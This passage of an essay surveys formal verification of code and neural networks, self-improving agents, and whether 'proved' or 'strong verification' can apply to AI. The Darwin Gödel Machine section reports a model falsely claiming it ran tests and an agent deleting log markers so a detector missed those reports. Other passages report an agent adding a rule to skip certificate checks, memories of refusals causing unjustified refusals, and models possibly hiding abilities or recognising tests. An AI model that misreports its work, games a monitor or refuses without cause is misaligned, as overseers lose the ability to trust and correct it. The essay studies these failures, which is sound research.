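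The division of labour resembles the gate in the tank example. People guided an AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if the checker in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, confirmed that it established the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and the description of the processor. An agent might still exploit a mistake in those 26,000 lines.

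Proofs about machine code don't depend on trusting the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for a similar project on x86, the type of processor in most servers. By contrast, Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and prove theorems about the copies. A second agent has accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of the code. But the only check that each copy matches the real function is testing on tens of thousands of inputs, so a theorem about the copy may be false of the original. The method has nevertheless led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that ordinary Python code could use to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

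### AI that writes code together with its proof

All these projects started from software that people had already written. A self-improving AI would write new code and have to prove it acceptable as it went. Tegmark said in his 2025 talk that when people supplied both the program and the specification, the success rate of AI provers had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When people supplied only the specification, success rates ranged from 27% to 82%, as mentioned earlier.

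Those were mostly short exercises. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu et al., 2025) used 849 proof tasks from eight real Rust systems that their developers had already verified. The best combination of model and agent completed more than 80% of the tasks.

Benchmarks of this kind need correct specifications to score against, and people are bad at writing them. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems in Lean. They found arguable errors in 80 of the reference specifications, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted. An AI could validly prove that its program meets one of these specifications even if the program doesn't do what the problem intended.

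The audit also found a problem that more care wouldn't solve, which is that an English description often has several reasonable readings, while CLEVER checks an AI's specification by asking for a proof that it is equivalent to a single reference. Given "return the second-largest number in the list" and the list 5, 5, 3, one reader will answer 5 and another 3. Both readings are defensible, but they are not equivalent. If half the specifications for small exercises are doubtful, a specification of friendliness, which leaves far more room for interpretation, is unlikely to be right on the first attempt. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, likewise argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

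### Proofs about neural networks

The AI systems that people worry about are neural networks, unlike any of the programs above. Tools for verifying neural networks exist, and they usually prove that for every input in a given set, the network's outputs stay within given bounds.

A tiny network shows how verifiers work. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes a − b and b − a, replaces any negative result with 0, and adds the two. The requirement is that the output never exceed 0.3. The verifier can't try every pair of inputs, so it calculates with ranges. Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Replacing negative values with 0 narrows each range to between 0 and 0.2, so the sum lies between 0 and 0.4, which is too wide a range to prove the requirement.

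The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the second result is 0. If b is larger, the first result is 0. The output is at most 0.2 in both cases, so the requirement holds for every permitted input.

The ranges were too wide because they allowed both differences to be positive at once, which is impossible. Splitting into cases rules this out, but each unit that might or might not output 0 can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2^300 cases. Practical tools first tighten the ranges as much as they can, then split only where necessary.

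In an early success in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, made up of 45 small networks of 300 units each. Five numbers describe the situation, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One of the properties was that the network never advises that there is no conflict if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This is a useful safety property, and it covers a whole region of situations.

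Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. Their annual competition, which held its sixth round in 2025, includes image classifiers with millions of parameters. But the properties verified at that size are usually local. A typical one is that every image within a very small distance of one particular photograph gets the same label as that photograph. Such a proof doesn't cover other photographs or show that the label is correct. If the classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog, the proof shows only that it will keep making this mistake when the image changes very slightly.

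In 2024, Jason Gross (who later worked on the Anthropic and Theorem project) and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. They then proved lower bounds on how often the networks would answer correctly over all possible inputs. Checking every input gave an exact figure but took the most computing. Shorter proofs relied on an understanding of how the network did the task, and they gave weaker bounds because small unexplained errors in the network added up. This is probably the closest anyone has come to what a proof about a trained system's aims would need, although it covers only small networks doing a simple task.

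Frontier models are vastly larger, but better tools might in time reduce that problem. A more basic problem is that the verifier needs one formula for the inputs and another for the acceptable outputs. Five numbers are enough to describe two aircraft, but nobody has a formula for the conversations in which a user is planning a crime, or for the answers that would be honest, for the same reasons that learned goals are hard to specify. A network with harmful aims could also satisfy any number of bounds on its outputs in situations where it would gain nothing by misbehaving.

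Self-improvement adds a difficulty because each of these proofs covers only one fixed set of parameters. Even a small round of retraining changes the parameters, and then the verifier usually has to start again.

### Self-improving systems that test their rewrites

Today's self-modifying systems mostly do not rely on proof. The clearest example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it modifies its own code, but it uses benchmark tests instead of proofs to judge whether a rewrite is beneficial.

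The system begins with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. It uses the parent's records of failed tasks to propose an improvement, and the parent makes the change to a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code. The new agent needn't beat its parent, because a poor agent sometimes has good descendants.

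After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Typical improvements were better tools for editing files and trying several solutions before choosing the best. The language model and the procedure that chose parents and ran the tests never changed, so the system rewrote much less of itself than a Gödel machine could.

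One of its experiments is a small example of an agent optimizing a stand-in for the intended goal. The language model sometimes reported that it had run tests when it hadn't. The researchers asked the system to reduce these false reports, which they detected by looking for special markers in the agent's logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which hid the false reports from the detector without stopping them. This agent would also have met a proof requirement whose specification used the same detector. The researchers noticed the problem because they could trace every change through the archive.

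*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys a range of self-improving systems. SICA, a coding agent that edits itself directly, improved its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds of editing. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents also lets the system rewrite the part that proposes improvements. Its longest reported experiment ran for 100 rounds and included a comparison with a version whose improvement procedure stayed fixed.

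Fifteen or 100 rounds is far fewer than the case for proofs depends on. With the invented risks used earlier, proof did better than testing only after about a hundred thousand rewrites. Over so few rounds, people can still inspect each version, and a slow accumulation of rare errors would be hard to see. The existing experiments can reveal large, fast changes in behaviour but can't show that behaviour would stay the same in the long run.

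In one experiment with Hyperagents, researchers planted tasks that used untrustworthy security certificates. The system responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect a connection from impostors. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks. Further rounds on a clean benchmark didn't remove the instruction, because the benchmark score didn't reward removing it.

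The survey collects other measurements, mostly from systems that learn or update without rewriting their own improvement procedure:

| What changed | Length of the experiment | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| A web agent stored memories of tasks it had carried out, or of requests it had refused | 106 steps | Memories of completed harmless tasks made unsafe actions more likely; memories of refusals made them less likely but led to more unjustified refusals |
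| Developers trained two language models further on harmless data | One pass through the data | The models complied with more harmful requests |
| A language model that writes news trained on generated text | 3 updates | Political bias grew more than with real text |
| An evaluator and the skills it judged changed together, without fixed reference points | Not stated in the survey | One measure of quality passed almost everything |

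The last row shows the same kind of failure as the tank example, where the controller installs a governor that lets everything through, but here nobody designed the failure. The system's score on a separate measure of skill rose at the same time, so anyone who watched only that score would have seen progress.

Some changes make a model safer. ReSI accepts an update only if it improves safety and keeps the model's helpfulness above a threshold. After one to three rounds, four models were safer on the tests, including tests with unfamiliar attacks. But Pu and colleagues found that researchers studying systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure focus mainly on gains in ability, and much less on whether the systems keep to their constraints. It is still unknown how well alignment holds up over a long series of such revisions.

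A gate made of tests is also far from sound. For one coding agent, the tests that came with its code rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed its behaviour. A set of tests chosen by automated search rejected 59.9%, but also wrongly rejected 4% of the revisions that didn't. Some of the missed changes may have been improvements, but tests that don't detect a change can't show whether it is one.

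Some newer systems restore part of the mathematical guarantee. SGM gives each update a share of a fixed allowance for error. If each share is half the previous one, the error rate falls fast enough to stop errors from accumulating. However, each update then needs stronger evidence than the last, and the guarantee still assumes that the tests measure the right thing under the right conditions. SEVerA checks candidate programs against formal contracts, which is closer to the original proposal, but the contracts cover only selected requirements.

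Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proved a limit that no improvement in an agent's search can overcome. The agent repairs small programs built as trees of AND, OR and XOR gates. It may change the gates in the bottom row, but a fixed rule forbids changes to the others, which are all AND. Suppose a program has four inputs and should output 1 if the first two are both 1 or the last two are both 1. Given the input 1, 1, 0, 0, it should output 1. But the bottom gate that receives the last two inputs outputs 0 whether it is AND, OR or XOR. The top gate is AND, so the program outputs 0 whichever gates the agent chooses for the bottom row.

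In the version with eight inputs, the agent can reach 81 programs with the rule and 2,187 without it. Lu also gave the unrestricted agent a better search method, which cut the average number of attempts the checker had to evaluate from 1,094 to about 10 but did not change the set of programs the agent could reach. Like the proof about the tank, this guarantee holds through any amount of self-improvement because it depends on a fixed rule and not on the agent. It limits what the agent can do but does not address the agent's goals.

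### What developers know about the aims of frontier models

For the most capable models, developers rely on argument from evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the possibility that its models are misaligned, meaning they have aims their developers didn't intend. It makes claims about likelihood, including that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is "very unlikely", and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

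Anthropic supports the first claim with its experience of earlier models, the results of training deliberately designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It also says this evidence could mislead if the models are hiding abilities or if they recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The second possibility is a milder form of the problem posed by Gumbau Mezquita's programs, which behave well on exactly the inputs a verifier checks.

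In October, the evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause one, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was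 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of Friendly AI excluded assurances that depend on an AI's limited ability, because they stop holding as the AI improves. Such an assurance may not last much longer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to the company's data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

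## Whether the verifier can be verified, and whether "strong verification" is the right name

People accept the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote about open-source libraries because a program checked them. That program could have a bug, and so could anything used to check it. If every verifier needs another verifier, it is unclear what anyone can claim by calling a system "proved" or "strongly verified".

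### Yampolskiy's theory of verifiers

Mathematicians have studied proofs closely but have paid much less attention to whatever checks them. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, proposed a general theory to fill this gap. He defines a verifier as an agent that can check a proof step by step, from the axioms to the theorem, and he sorts verifiers in three ways:

- By what they check, which may be a mathematical proof, a program, the behaviour of an AI or a scientific theory.
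- By what they are. A verifier may be a person, the whole community of mathematicians, a program, or a person working with a program. He also includes hypothetical ones, such as a superintelligence or an "oracle" that could solve the halting problem.
- By their properties. For example, a probabilistic verifier samples parts of a proof and grows more confident with each part, and a self-verifier checks its own accuracy.

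Verifying a verifier leads to a regress. A program that accepts a proof might have a bug, so a second program checks it, a person checks the second program, and a colleague checks the person's work. Any of them could make a mistake, and the chain eventually ends, usually with a single human whose brain nobody knows how to verify. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking raises the probability that a proof is correct towards certainty but never guarantees it.

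Yampolskiy extends this to AI by arguing that "AI cannot be verified because AI itself can serve as a verifier". But a pocket calculator can also serve as a verifier, since it can check that 37 × 43 is 1,591. The argument therefore applies to calculators as much as to AI, and to every proof in mathematics. He accepts this wider conclusion, and says that his own argument is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is".

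In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) grants that people can verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe, and calls such a program fully controllable and safe. The regress applies to that program too, so the regress can't be what makes advanced AI different. His other reason is that an AI learns new behaviour and acts in situations its designers didn't foresee. He suggests that more capable systems are harder to predict, control or verify. This may well be true of many systems, but he doesn't prove it, and the pump with a fixed governor is an exception, however capable its controller becomes.

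Verifier theory is so far a research programme without results. The 2016 paper states no axioms and proves no theorems about verifiers. It describes unverifiability as more general than Gödel's incompleteness theorem but doesn't state it precisely enough to compare the two. It ends with a list of questions, some of them good, such as whether a group of verifiers is more powerful than its members and whether somebody could attack a verifier by hiding the attack in the proof it is checking.

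How much a group of verifiers improves on a single one depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer overlooks 10% of the errors in a set of proofs. If they do so independently, two reviewers together overlook 1% and three overlook 0.1%. But if 2% of the errors come from an assumption that every reviewer shares, adding reviewers will never bring the share they overlook below 2%. More checking therefore doesn't always bring people closer to certainty, and it helps most when the verifiers differ from one another.

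The regress also weakens the case for proofs less than it may seem to. If the same checker examines every rewrite, a bug in it is a single risk shared by all the rewrites, however many there are. But an AI searching for proofs that the checker will accept might find the bug and exploit it.

### Why people are not enough

Human reviewers miss many errors. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects examples, finds that the proof is wrong much more often than the theorem. When German publishers were preparing David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired the mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them, which took her three years. She repaired all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems.

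This is less reassuring for a self-improving AI than for mathematics. Mathematicians mostly try to prove statements they already have good reasons to believe, so even a flawed proof often has a true conclusion. An AI that searches for any rewrite its gate will accept may have no such reasons to believe the statements it tries to prove. If a flaw in the gate lets through proofs of a few false statements, the search could lead directly to them.

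### Checkers small enough to read

The usual practical reply to the regress is to use a checker so small that people can inspect all of it. The program that searches for a proof can then be enormous and unreliable, as long as it writes out its reasoning in a form the checker can verify. Logicians call this the de Bruijn criterion, and it is why people can use proofs from an AI they don't trust.

HOL Light, a widely used theorem prover, takes a similar approach. HOL stands for higher-order logic, a language for reasoning about objects, functions, functions of functions, and so on. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales, 2014) explains that HOL Light has a core, or kernel, of only about 400 lines of code, which contains the rules of inference and the three mathematical axioms. The rest of the system can search for proofs by any method, but the programming language, OCaml, is meant to let only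 the kernel create a theorem, so every theorem has to go through those 400 lines, however long its proof is.

Many computer scientists, logicians and mathematicians, including Hales, have read the kernel, but reading it doesn't reveal problems in the language it's written in. OCaml used to let programs alter a piece of text after creating it, so a program could prove one theorem and then edit the theorem to state something else. A malicious proof script could therefore have defeated the verifier even if the kernel's 400 lines had no mistakes, which answers Yampolskiy's question about attacks, at least for this system.

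Readers also miss errors in the kernel itself. Jared Davis designed the kernel of Milawa, another theorem prover, to be simple and obviously correct. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015) describes two bugs that Davis and Myreen found when they tried to prove the kernel correct. One was an omission from a table, and the other let the kernel accept certain badly formed definitions. Both were visible in the main text of Davis's dissertation, which many careful people had read. Neither seems to have let Milawa prove anything false, but they show that careful reading is not enough to check even a short program.

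### Provers that verify other provers

A theorem prover is trustworthy if it never accepts a false statement. Davis and Myreen divide this into three claims: the logic proves only true statements, the prover's source code follows the logic, and the computer runs the source code correctly.

John Harrison used HOL Light to prove the claim about its own logic and a simplified version of the claim about its source code. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent prover of this kind can't prove that its whole logic is consistent without an added assumption, so Harrison gave two proofs of consistency. The first used ordinary HOL Light and covered the logic without the axiom of infinity, which implies that there are infinitely many objects. The second covered the full logic, but used HOL Light with one stronger axiom added.

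For a closely related logic, *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) identifies exactly where the stronger axiom becomes necessary. Without infinity, one object and two truth values are enough to build a model, which is a small mathematical world in which the logic's statements are true or false. Every function in this world is a finite table. From statements that are true in this world, the rules of inference derive only others that are true in it. A contradiction is false in it, so the logic can't prove one.

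They then added infinitely many statements: there is at least one object, at least two, at least three, and so on. The prover still needed no help, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these statements, and a large enough finite world makes all of those true.

The axiom of infinity is different because it is a single statement that no finite world satisfies. It says that some function gives different outputs for different inputs and yet misses at least one object, as adding 1 to a whole number never gives 0. Proving that the logic is consistent with this axiom requires assuming that a large enough collection of sets exists. Most mathematicians would accept this assumption because standard set theory already provides such a collection, but self-checking cannot remove the need for it.

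The other two claims are about software, and later projects went much further in proving them. For Milawa, Davis and Magnus Myreen proved all three claims in a different prover, HOL4. They also wrote and verified a new system to run Milawa's code, because existing ones were too large to verify. Their final theorem covers everything from the meaning of the logic to the machine code. Building and verifying the whole system took about four person-years.

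*Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016) describes a more general method, which Kumar and his colleagues used when the verified CakeML compiler translated its own source code. An ordinary compiler that did this could carry forward a hidden flaw of the kind Ken Thompson described. They avoided this by doing the translation inside HOL4, as a series of logical steps, without running an older copy of the compiler, so an attacker would have had to corrupt HOL4 instead.

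Candle combines these lines of work. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, it is a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, and its developers have proved that every fact it exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof again reaches down to the machine code, but it covers only what the kernel sends through one special output channel, not a "theorem" that another part of the program prints on the screen.

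| System | What the proof covers | Prover used for the proof | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | The logic and a simplified model of the kernel | HOL Light, with a stronger axiom for the full logic | HOL Light's own reasoning, OCaml, the operating system and the hardware |
| Milawa | The logic, a kernel of 1,700 lines and 8,200 lines of machine code that run it | HOL4 | HOL4, a C program of 200 lines, the operating system, the model of the processor and the hardware |
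| CakeML | The compiler and the interactive program that contains it, down to machine code | HOL4 | HOL4, a C program of about 30 lines and the tools that compile it, the operating system, the model of the processor and the hardware |
| Candle | A complete prover, down to machine code | HOL4 | HOL4, a C compiler, Linux and the hardware |

The last column is never empty, but its contents have changed. For HOL Light it includes the whole of OCaml, and a language system of that kind can take up tens of megabytes of source code. For Milawa and CakeML, the unverified code that developers had to write themselves is short enough to read in an afternoon. The column also still includes the definitions. If somebody has defined "true" wrongly in HOL4, the theorem about Milawa doesn't have its intended meaning.

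Every row still includes hardware. A proof can cover a mathematical model of a processor, but somebody has to test whether the real chip behaves like the model. Random memory faults can also still occur, and Hales notes that their rate depends partly on the computer's altitude.

A prover that verifies itself provides weaker evidence of its correctness than it may appear to. A program that prints "valid" for every input would also print "valid" when given a proof of its own correctness. A failure would be informative, but a pass could come from a perfect checker or a useless one. Kumar acknowledges this and says that the regress of verifying each verifier has to stop somewhere, but that people can push it back.

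His main answer is that other programs can check a proof. Researchers have automatically translated the proof about HOL Light's kernel into HOL4 and HOL Zero, and both provers accepted it. A bug would now have to affect all three programs to let a faulty proof through. This removes most of the doubt about bugs in one program's code, but less of the doubt about the logic, since all three use nearly the same one. Kumar also found that the proofs about his compiler were too large to export to another prover with the tools he had.

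### A prover that replaces its own checker

Milawa is also a small example of what Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber wanted, a program that rewrites itself only after checking a proof. Its original checker accepts only very small steps, which makes proofs extremely long. When Milawa starts up, it replaces this checker with a more powerful one, and repeats the process until it has made ten replacements. The later checkers can do in one step what takes the original a great many. Before each replacement, the current checker has to accept a proof that the new one is sound.

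Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle through its definition of "sound". According to Davis's description of the system on the Kookamara website, each new checker must accept only formulas that the original checker could also have accepted. The current checker therefore has to prove only that its replacement won't accept anything new, not that its own theorems are true. People proved outside Milawa, in HOL4, that the original checker accepts only truths. The rule that lets an AI install a successor once it has proved that the successor follows the old rules divides the work in the same way.

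The most powerful version of Milawa found the proofs that justified its own installation. This was safe because it wrote them in a form the original checker could verify. An AI could do the same for its successors, and nobody would have to trust the AI that designed them.

But Milawa improves only in speed. The final version can't prove anything that the first couldn't have proved with enough time and memory, and Davis designed all the replacements in advance. Its requirement is also unusually easy to state, because "accepts only formulas with a proof" is already a mathematical property. A series of AI systems could preserve a requirement this way only if somebody had first written it down.

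### "Provably secure" and "provably friendly"

Even a perfect checker wouldn't justify every use of the word "proved". Cryptographers learned this with the phrase "provable security", and MIRI used their experience as a warning about claims to have proved friendliness.

Rabin's proof about his encryption scheme is typical. It shows only that one kind of attack fails if factoring is hard, and nobody had proved that factoring is hard. The label "provably secure" leaves out both this assumption and the restriction to one kind of attack.

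The proof may also be wrong. One digital signature scheme had been called "provably secure" for two years when Hwang and colleagues broke it in 2009. A mechanical checker would probably have caught the error, since it was in a four-page proof. It wouldn't have caught the flaw behind Rivest's attack on Rabin's encryption, where the proof was correct but the requirement was incomplete. Better provers reduce the risk of a wrong proof but not the risk of an incomplete requirement.

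The same two doubts, about the specification and the reasoning, led MIRI to conclude that nothing can be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense. MIRI's staff tried not to use the phrase because people often took it as a promise of absolute safety.

Readers often attributed the phrase to Yudkowsky. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the MIRI article, at first couldn't find an example, but a reader later sent him several similar passages. In October 2008, Yudkowsky used "provably correct Friendly AI" in a post without explaining it, and in a comment that month he wrote of a "Friendly AI that (provably correctly) self-improves".

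In Yudkowsky's comment, "provably" describes how the AI rewrites itself, which fits his comparison with chip design and his hope for proofs about code. In the post, it seems to describe the AI as a whole. An engineer might still read "provably correct" as "meets its specification", but most people would take it to mean that the AI can be proved good. Yudkowsky's wording made it easy for critics to conclude, wrongly, that he expected certainty.

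Jilk wanted to drop what he called "language of certainty". His examples include "guarantee" and "ensure" in Nick Bostrom's work, "prove" in the article by Russell and colleagues, and Yudkowsky's phrase "exact application of an exact art". He argued that people should stop talking as if they could be certain what a general AI will cause in the world, since nobody can be. To a significant extent, he wrote, "we will simply have to take our chances". He also thought that comparing every plan with perfect safety drew attention away from the risks people can reduce.

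This is good advice about outcomes. Nobody should say that an AI is proved to benefit people when the proof concerns only its code. But Jilk doesn't object to every use of the word "proved". He proves a theorem himself, and he thinks engineers could prove a governor correct by hand. In both cases the word describes a claim with exact terms and stated assumptions.

### What "proved" means

Engineers who verify software defend the word in the same way. To them, "proved" has always meant "follows from these assumptions". The developers of seL4 publish a list of their assumptions, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that these "are not limitations or problems", because they show people exactly where to look. For one type of processor, for example, the proof assumes that only about 340 lines of assembly code are correct. Someone who wants to trust the system can check a few small, specific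 assumptions like this one instead of many thousands of lines of code.

This is a strong defence of the word, but it depends on two things. One is that the list of assumptions is complete. No theorem can establish that, because the proof is about a model, and the model omits whatever its designers didn't think of. For example, cryptographers whose models left out a computer's power use didn't list "attackers won't measure the power supply" as an assumption, because they hadn't realised they were making it.

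The other is that people can judge the assumptions. An engineer can review 340 lines of assembly code and test a processor. A proof that an AI is friendly might instead assume that a million-line specification captures human values and that a model of society is accurate. The theorem would have the same form as the one about seL4, and a machine could check it just as rigorously. But listing the assumptions would no longer make trust much easier, because they would include nearly everything people were worried about.

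The defence also works only when the people who hear the claim know its assumptions. Engineers who know them can use "seL4 can't crash" as a convenient summary, but "the AI is proved friendly" would reach politicians, investors and the public, most of whom would never see the assumptions. Jilk's caution is therefore reasonable even if every engineer involved uses the word correctly.

### Senses of "strong verification"

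"Strong verification" has the same difficulty and another of its own, which is that people have used "strong" and "weak" verification for other distinctions.

In philosophy, strong and weak verification differ in how conclusive the evidence can be. A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), called a statement verifiable in the strong sense if experience could conclusively establish its truth, and in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. He chose the weak sense as his test of whether a statement has factual meaning, because the strong sense would have excluded general laws such as "arsenic is poisonous", which cover an unlimited number of cases. "This AI will benefit people in every situation" is also a claim about the world that covers an unlimited number of cases, so by Ayer's standard nobody could strongly verify it either. Yampolskiy goes further and denies that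 even mathematical proofs can be conclusively certain.

Recent work on language models distinguishes strong from weak verification by effort and reliability. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use "strong verification" for careful checking of a model's answer, for example by a person who reads it line by line or tests it in the real world. Their "weak verification" is a quick automatic check that scores the answer, and they study when that check is good enough.

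Suppose a strong check carries a penalty of 1, and wrongly accepting or rejecting an answer carries a penalty of 10. Suppose also that the scores are accurate, so that 95% of the answers with a score of 95% are correct. Accepting such an answer without a strong check has an expected penalty of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is lower than the penalty of 1 for checking it. For an answer with a score of 50%, accepting or rejecting it without a strong check has an expected penalty of 5, so checking is better. With these invented numbers, the best policy is to accept answers that score above 90%, reject those below 10%, and check the rest.

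Real scores are often inaccurate, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed a method that adjusts the two thresholds as it runs, using strong checks on a small random sample of the other answers. It keeps both kinds of error close to chosen limits, regardless of the questions asked or the quality of the quick check. On mathematical problems and puzzles, it was about as reliable as checking everything, with far fewer strong checks. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) extends the approach to choosing among several weak verifiers.

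Kiyani and colleagues define the strong verifier's judgement as correct, so strong verification in their sense involves no regress of verifiers checking other verifiers. This definition is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but it would be a large assumption if the verifier were a person judging the design of an AI more intelligent than any human.

Their guarantee also differs in kind from that of a sound gate. A 1% limit on wrongly accepted answers lets through about ten of every thousand bad answers. That might be acceptable to a company that answers customers' questions, but a self-improving AI might not keep its goal intact, because a single bad rewrite could change the verifier that judges all later ones.

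"Strong verification" is a poor name for a proof that an AI will pursue its goal in every situation and through every rewrite. "Strong" suggests that the checking is especially reliable, but the ambitious part of the claim is how much the theorem covers. Reliability and coverage can vary independently. A proof in Candle that a program never crashes would be about as reliable as proofs get, yet it would establish very little about the program. A panel of experts might conclude that an AI is friendly, which is a far larger claim, after much less reliable checks.

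"Proof of goal preservation" would be a better name for the part about rewrites, since it identifies the property and doesn't imply that the goal is good. Someone who knows the term "strong verification" from work on language models could hear that an AI had passed it and reasonably conclude that a person had read the AI's answers. Even with the better name, a speaker should say which system the proof is about and what it assumes.
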